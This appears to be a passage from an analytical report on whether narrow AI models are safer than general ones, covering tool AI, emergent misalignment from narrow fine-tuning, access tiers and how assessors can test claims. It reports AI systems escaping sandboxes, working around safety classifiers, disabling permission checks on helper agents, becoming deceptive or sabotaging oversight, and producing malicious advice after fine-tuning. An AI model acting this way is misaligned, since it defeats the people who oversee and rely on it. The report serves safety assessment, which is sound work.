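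The evidence that narrow models are easier to understand is also limited. Michaud and colleagues showed that group lasso training made the dense connections of a parity network sparse. This is encouraging, but the network had only two hidden layers. Pruning a language model might instead pack more features into each remaining neuron. The best decomposition of a language model's weights so far was done on a model with only 67 million parameters, and it noticeably worsened the model's predictions. A developer who sells a small model as "verifiable" should be able to say which property someone has proved.

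### Too narrow to act alone

The third reason concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer stop an AI system from pursuing some aim. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a system needs a broad range of skills to operate autonomously in the world, though they call this idea more imaginative than the others. If so, people might get most of what they want from AI by using many narrow "tools", and still make the decisions themselves.

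Eric Drexler developed a version of this idea, which he called comprehensive AI services, in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and stops when it has delivered the result. Services can also develop new services. A society could therefore have AI that excels at everything without a single system that both does this and has goals of its own. Tegmark has since argued for tool AI too, as has Anthony Aguirre in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants developers not to build them.

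One objection is that people can connect narrow systems to one another, and the combination may have the breadth that each part lacks. When Anthropic gave its general model Claude Mythos 5.1 some open-source tools for designing and folding proteins, nearly half of the proteins it designed for 12 targets attached to their target in laboratory tests. Anthropic gives 10 to 15 per cent as the typical success rate in the field. It doesn't report what expert users achieved with the same tools on the same targets, so it's unclear how much of the success was due to the general model, but the tools couldn't have planned the project on their own.

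Drexler accepted that services would be combined into larger ones. His argument depends on what coordinates them. The arrangement is still a set of tools if a person decides which protein to design next and checks each result, but the narrowness of the tools provides little safety when a general model does this for weeks without supervision.

The other objection is economic. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AIs that can act will tend to beat those that only advise, because they don't have to wait for a human and can choose their own experiments. Customers do seem to value this autonomy. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, set a frontier model to work on a mock power plant with almost no instructions. Dragos's chief AI officer told Help Net Security, with evident approval, that the model found two previously unknown vulnerabilities on its own.

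A narrow model's safety also depends on which skills it has. An AI system trying to avoid human control would need above all to write code and get around computer security, and knowledge of Roman history wouldn't help. In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined vulnerabilities to break out of isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. A truly narrow security model might do this just as well, if someone could make one as strong.

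General models already show milder behaviour of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers, and very rare ones in which it launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. These happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. A narrow coding model could have done the same things, though a weather model couldn't, so the argument from breadth is much stronger for systems that return a forecast or a protein sequence than for those that issue commands on a computer.

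### Narrow training that changes a whole model

A general model that a hospital has fine-tuned for radiology retains in its weights nearly everything else it had learned, and the fine-tuning can also change how it behaves on other subjects.

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for teaching, so the code alone did not cause it.

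Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with many other kinds of narrow data. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and asked it 44 unrelated questions. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but the correct answers did not. A model trained on bad advice about cars, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

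To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They recorded the model's activity on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased the most. They added each feature's direction to the activity of the original GPT-4o to see whether the model started to misbehave. Ten features had a strong effect, and subtracting them made misaligned models behave better. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined.

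Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to represent many kinds of character from its original training text, including nasty ones. A nasty character would give bad advice about cars, so training the model to give such advice can also strengthen that character. They found further evidence in reinforcement learning, where the model still became misaligned even though it received only a score for each answer, not a bad answer to copy. Those scores probably carry too little information to teach a model malice from nothing, but they could select a character it had already learned.

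Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) support this account in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, which reports similar features in four open models. By strengthening single features, they caused as many as 62 per cent of a well-behaved model's answers to be misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A network trained only on weather data has not been trained on such stories, so it should have no villain persona to bring out. Nobody seems to have tested whether a pruned language model keeps one.

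The damage is uneven, which makes it easy to miss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions reveal much more of it than others. The original model's internal activity on a question could help predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case in which the model stayed better aligned while learning the narrow task equally well.

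Repair can be easy or only partial. Wang and colleagues fully reversed the effect of the insecure code by training on 200 harmless examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead tried to correct a misaligned model, Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on risky financial data, while it was running. It used two methods to push the model's activity towards honesty, along a direction taken from the original model.

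| Measure | Original | After fine-tuning | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |
| Honesty test | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

Both corrections made the model more honest than it was at the start, but more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. A good honesty score would therefore have been misleading about its safety.

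A company with decent data shouldn't expect fine-tuning to make its billing assistant broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on human-written data produced broad misalignment only when the resulting model was also slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. When Wang and colleagues' models learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they didn't become broadly misaligned either, though they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The experiments still show that a developer can't assume narrow training affects only the trained skill, so someone has to test the model on other subjects afterwards, even if customers aren't supposed to ask about them.

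### How developers narrow their models in 2026

The leading developers mostly limit who can use the dangerous skills of the general models they sell, rather than removing those skills. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's system card, and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but its classifiers redirect certain kinds of request, such as writing exploits or doing research in the life sciences, to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos is for vetted organisations and has fewer restrictions in these areas.

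Anthropic's generally available models block most computer security work, but since October 2026 professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of wider access, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a similar arrangement for biology, in which vetted developers and US government partners can use a model called GPT-Rosalind.

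OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak, the company's programme for security professionals. The Blue tier removes the safeguards around the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Red tier offers models with further training in security. The paper also reports how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits.

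| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the Blue tier | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber in the Red tier | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber in the Red tier | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference to how Sol responded to these requests, because Sol had also learned in training to refuse them. OpenAI had to train the model further to remove the refusals. Much of the skill was already in Sol, the general model, but its refusals hid this in the table. Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports on them, and also on a hard test of exploit development in its standard form. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on other tests, including an easier one of exploit development.

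Roland and colleagues make this criticism of refusals and classifiers in general. Such safeguards restrict a model's output but leave the skill intact, so a user who gets around them has the full model. The researchers would ideally train separate models for different users, because security engineers have long held that people should have only the permissions their task requires. They propose GRAM as a cheaper substitute for this.

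Access tiers do have advantages over removal. Fable 5 did not allow the public to look for vulnerabilities in source code, and Anthropic was able to allow it in Fable 5.1 by changing the safeguards and leaving the weights alone. Vetted users get the skill at full strength, whereas a model with removable parts may be worse at it. The developer can also respond within days to a new danger that nobody foresaw when training began.

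The safeguards also interfere with harmless work. Anthropic says Fable's classifiers will keep blocking some benign requests while it works to make them more precise. On an agentic coding test, the same weights scored 60.9 per cent as Mythos and 55.8 per cent as Fable, which hands blocked security tasks to an older model.

The safeguards work only while the weights stay private. If someone stole or published them, there would be no difference between Fable and Mythos. Competitors can also use thousands of fake accounts to distil the model into a student that has no safeguards. Anthropic has made this harder in Fable 5.1. It also reports no evidence so far of a trick that defeats the classifiers in the most serious way.

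Some developers also train a specialist to limit itself. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* reports that the company trained this model to stay within the scope that researchers set. In a test with a tempting target outside that scope, the model left the target alone 99.93 per cent of the time, and every time when it also received safety instructions. If real work resembled the test, a company that ran 1,000 such jobs without the instructions, at a rate of 7 failures per 10,000 attempts, would have about an even chance of at least one failure.

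### What to ask when someone calls a model narrow

An assessor should first find out whether the model is supposed to be narrow in its use, its behaviour or its weights.

| Narrow in | What the developer is claiming | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Customers apply the model to one kind of task | The contract and the settings of the product |
| Behaviour | The model declines or fails at other tasks | Tests on other tasks with the safeguards on, including determined attempts to get around them |
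| Weights | The model lacks the other skills | Tests with safeguards and refusals switched off, then a relearning test |

Fable 5.1 behaves more narrowly than Mythos 5.1, but its weights are just as broad. Anthropic therefore used Mythos to test for weapons-related skills, and identified the version behind each result in the system card. An assessor who receives only the public version of a model can't check a claim about its weights, because a refusal looks the same in the results as ignorance. In OpenAI's figures, refusals accounted for most of a gap of more than 90 percentage points.

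Which claims are plausible depends on how the developer made the model. If the developer fine-tuned a general model, they can rarely show more than narrow use and behaviour, and the assessor should ask for tests on unrelated subjects from before and after the fine-tuning. If the developer trained the model from scratch on one domain, the assessor should ask what else was in the data and how dangerous the domain is. If the developer pruned a general model, the assessor should ask for results from outside the domain.

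The number of tests also matters. If a model gives no harmful answers in n independent tests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. With 44 questions, each asked once, the rate could be nearly 7 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an assessor needs about 3,000 tests with no harmful answers, and more if the questions are similar.

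The assessor should also ask what the model will be connected to. A radiology model that returns a report to a doctor poses a different risk from the same model with access to hospital records, a web browser and a general assistant that decides what to do next. In the second case, the assessor needs to assess the whole combined system, which is hardly narrow.
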